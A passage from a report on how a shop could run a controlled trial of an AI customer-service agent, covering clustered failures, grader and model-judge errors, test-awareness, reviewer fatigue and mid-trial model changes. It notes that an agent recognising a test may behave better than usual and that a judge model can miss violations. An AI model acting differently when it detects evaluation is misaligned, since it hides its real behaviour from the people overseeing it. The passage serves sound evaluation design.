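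Failures may also cluster in time. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars left autonomous mode. For two of the four companies, monthly counts varied two to three times as much as independent events would. After they allowed for this, a weak sign of improvement at Waymo was no longer distinguishable from chance. If failures in these experiments varied three times as much as independent events would, the number of cases needed to tell 1% from 2% would rise to 6,900 per group. Running all six groups at the same time would help, since a bad day would then affect them all.

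### Threats to the results

Graders make mistakes. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky checked 50 statements from their database, which had gone through extensive quality controls, they disagreed with three labels and couldn't settle three others. If the shop's graders wrongly reported a violation in 1% of clean cases, the number of cases needed to tell 1% from 2% would rise from 2,300 to about 3,900 per group. Two people should grade each case without knowing its group, with a third to settle disagreements. Some of the agents' mistakes take time to appear, so the shop should wait perhaps 90 days for complaints and bank reversals before it makes its final count.

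A model could grade the cases more cheaply, but it might miss most violations, as one of Im's judges did. It might also make different errors in different groups. Kang and colleagues note that one guard leaves a "policy violation" message in the transcript when it blocks an action, while the other leaves no trace. A judge could mistake that message for evidence that the violation went through. The shop should remove such messages before grading and have people check random samples from every group, including cases that the judge passed.

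An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Using real customers mostly avoids this problem, and the prompt shouldn't mention the trial. The shop would still need some planted cases, because serious violations are rare. It could build them from old conversations and compare the agent's behaviour on them with its behaviour on similar live cases. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the results from the planted cases.

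Staff may be more careful while someone is watching, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that neither their activity nor their confidence shows whether they are reviewing well. The shop should rely on its ordinary logs, plant a few errors in reviewers' queues, and run the trial long enough to see whether performance drops after the first weeks.

Staff can also carry effects from one group to another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each extra escalation tires reviewers, so escalating everything can be less safe than escalating less. A group with many blocked refunds could therefore make reviewers worse at handling every other group's cases. At Alibaba, workers with the agent also got slightly better ratings on chats where it wasn't involved. Assigning each reviewer at random to one group per shift would reduce this mixing, but the analysis would have to count shifts as well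 as cases.

Finally, the supplier may change the model during the trial. Anthropic released several new models between August and December 2025, so a trial of several months could easily outlast the version it started with. The shop should get a contract that keeps the version fixed. If the supplier withdraws it anyway, all groups should switch on the same day. The shop should then analyse the periods before and after the switch separately and restart the count of clean runs from zero.
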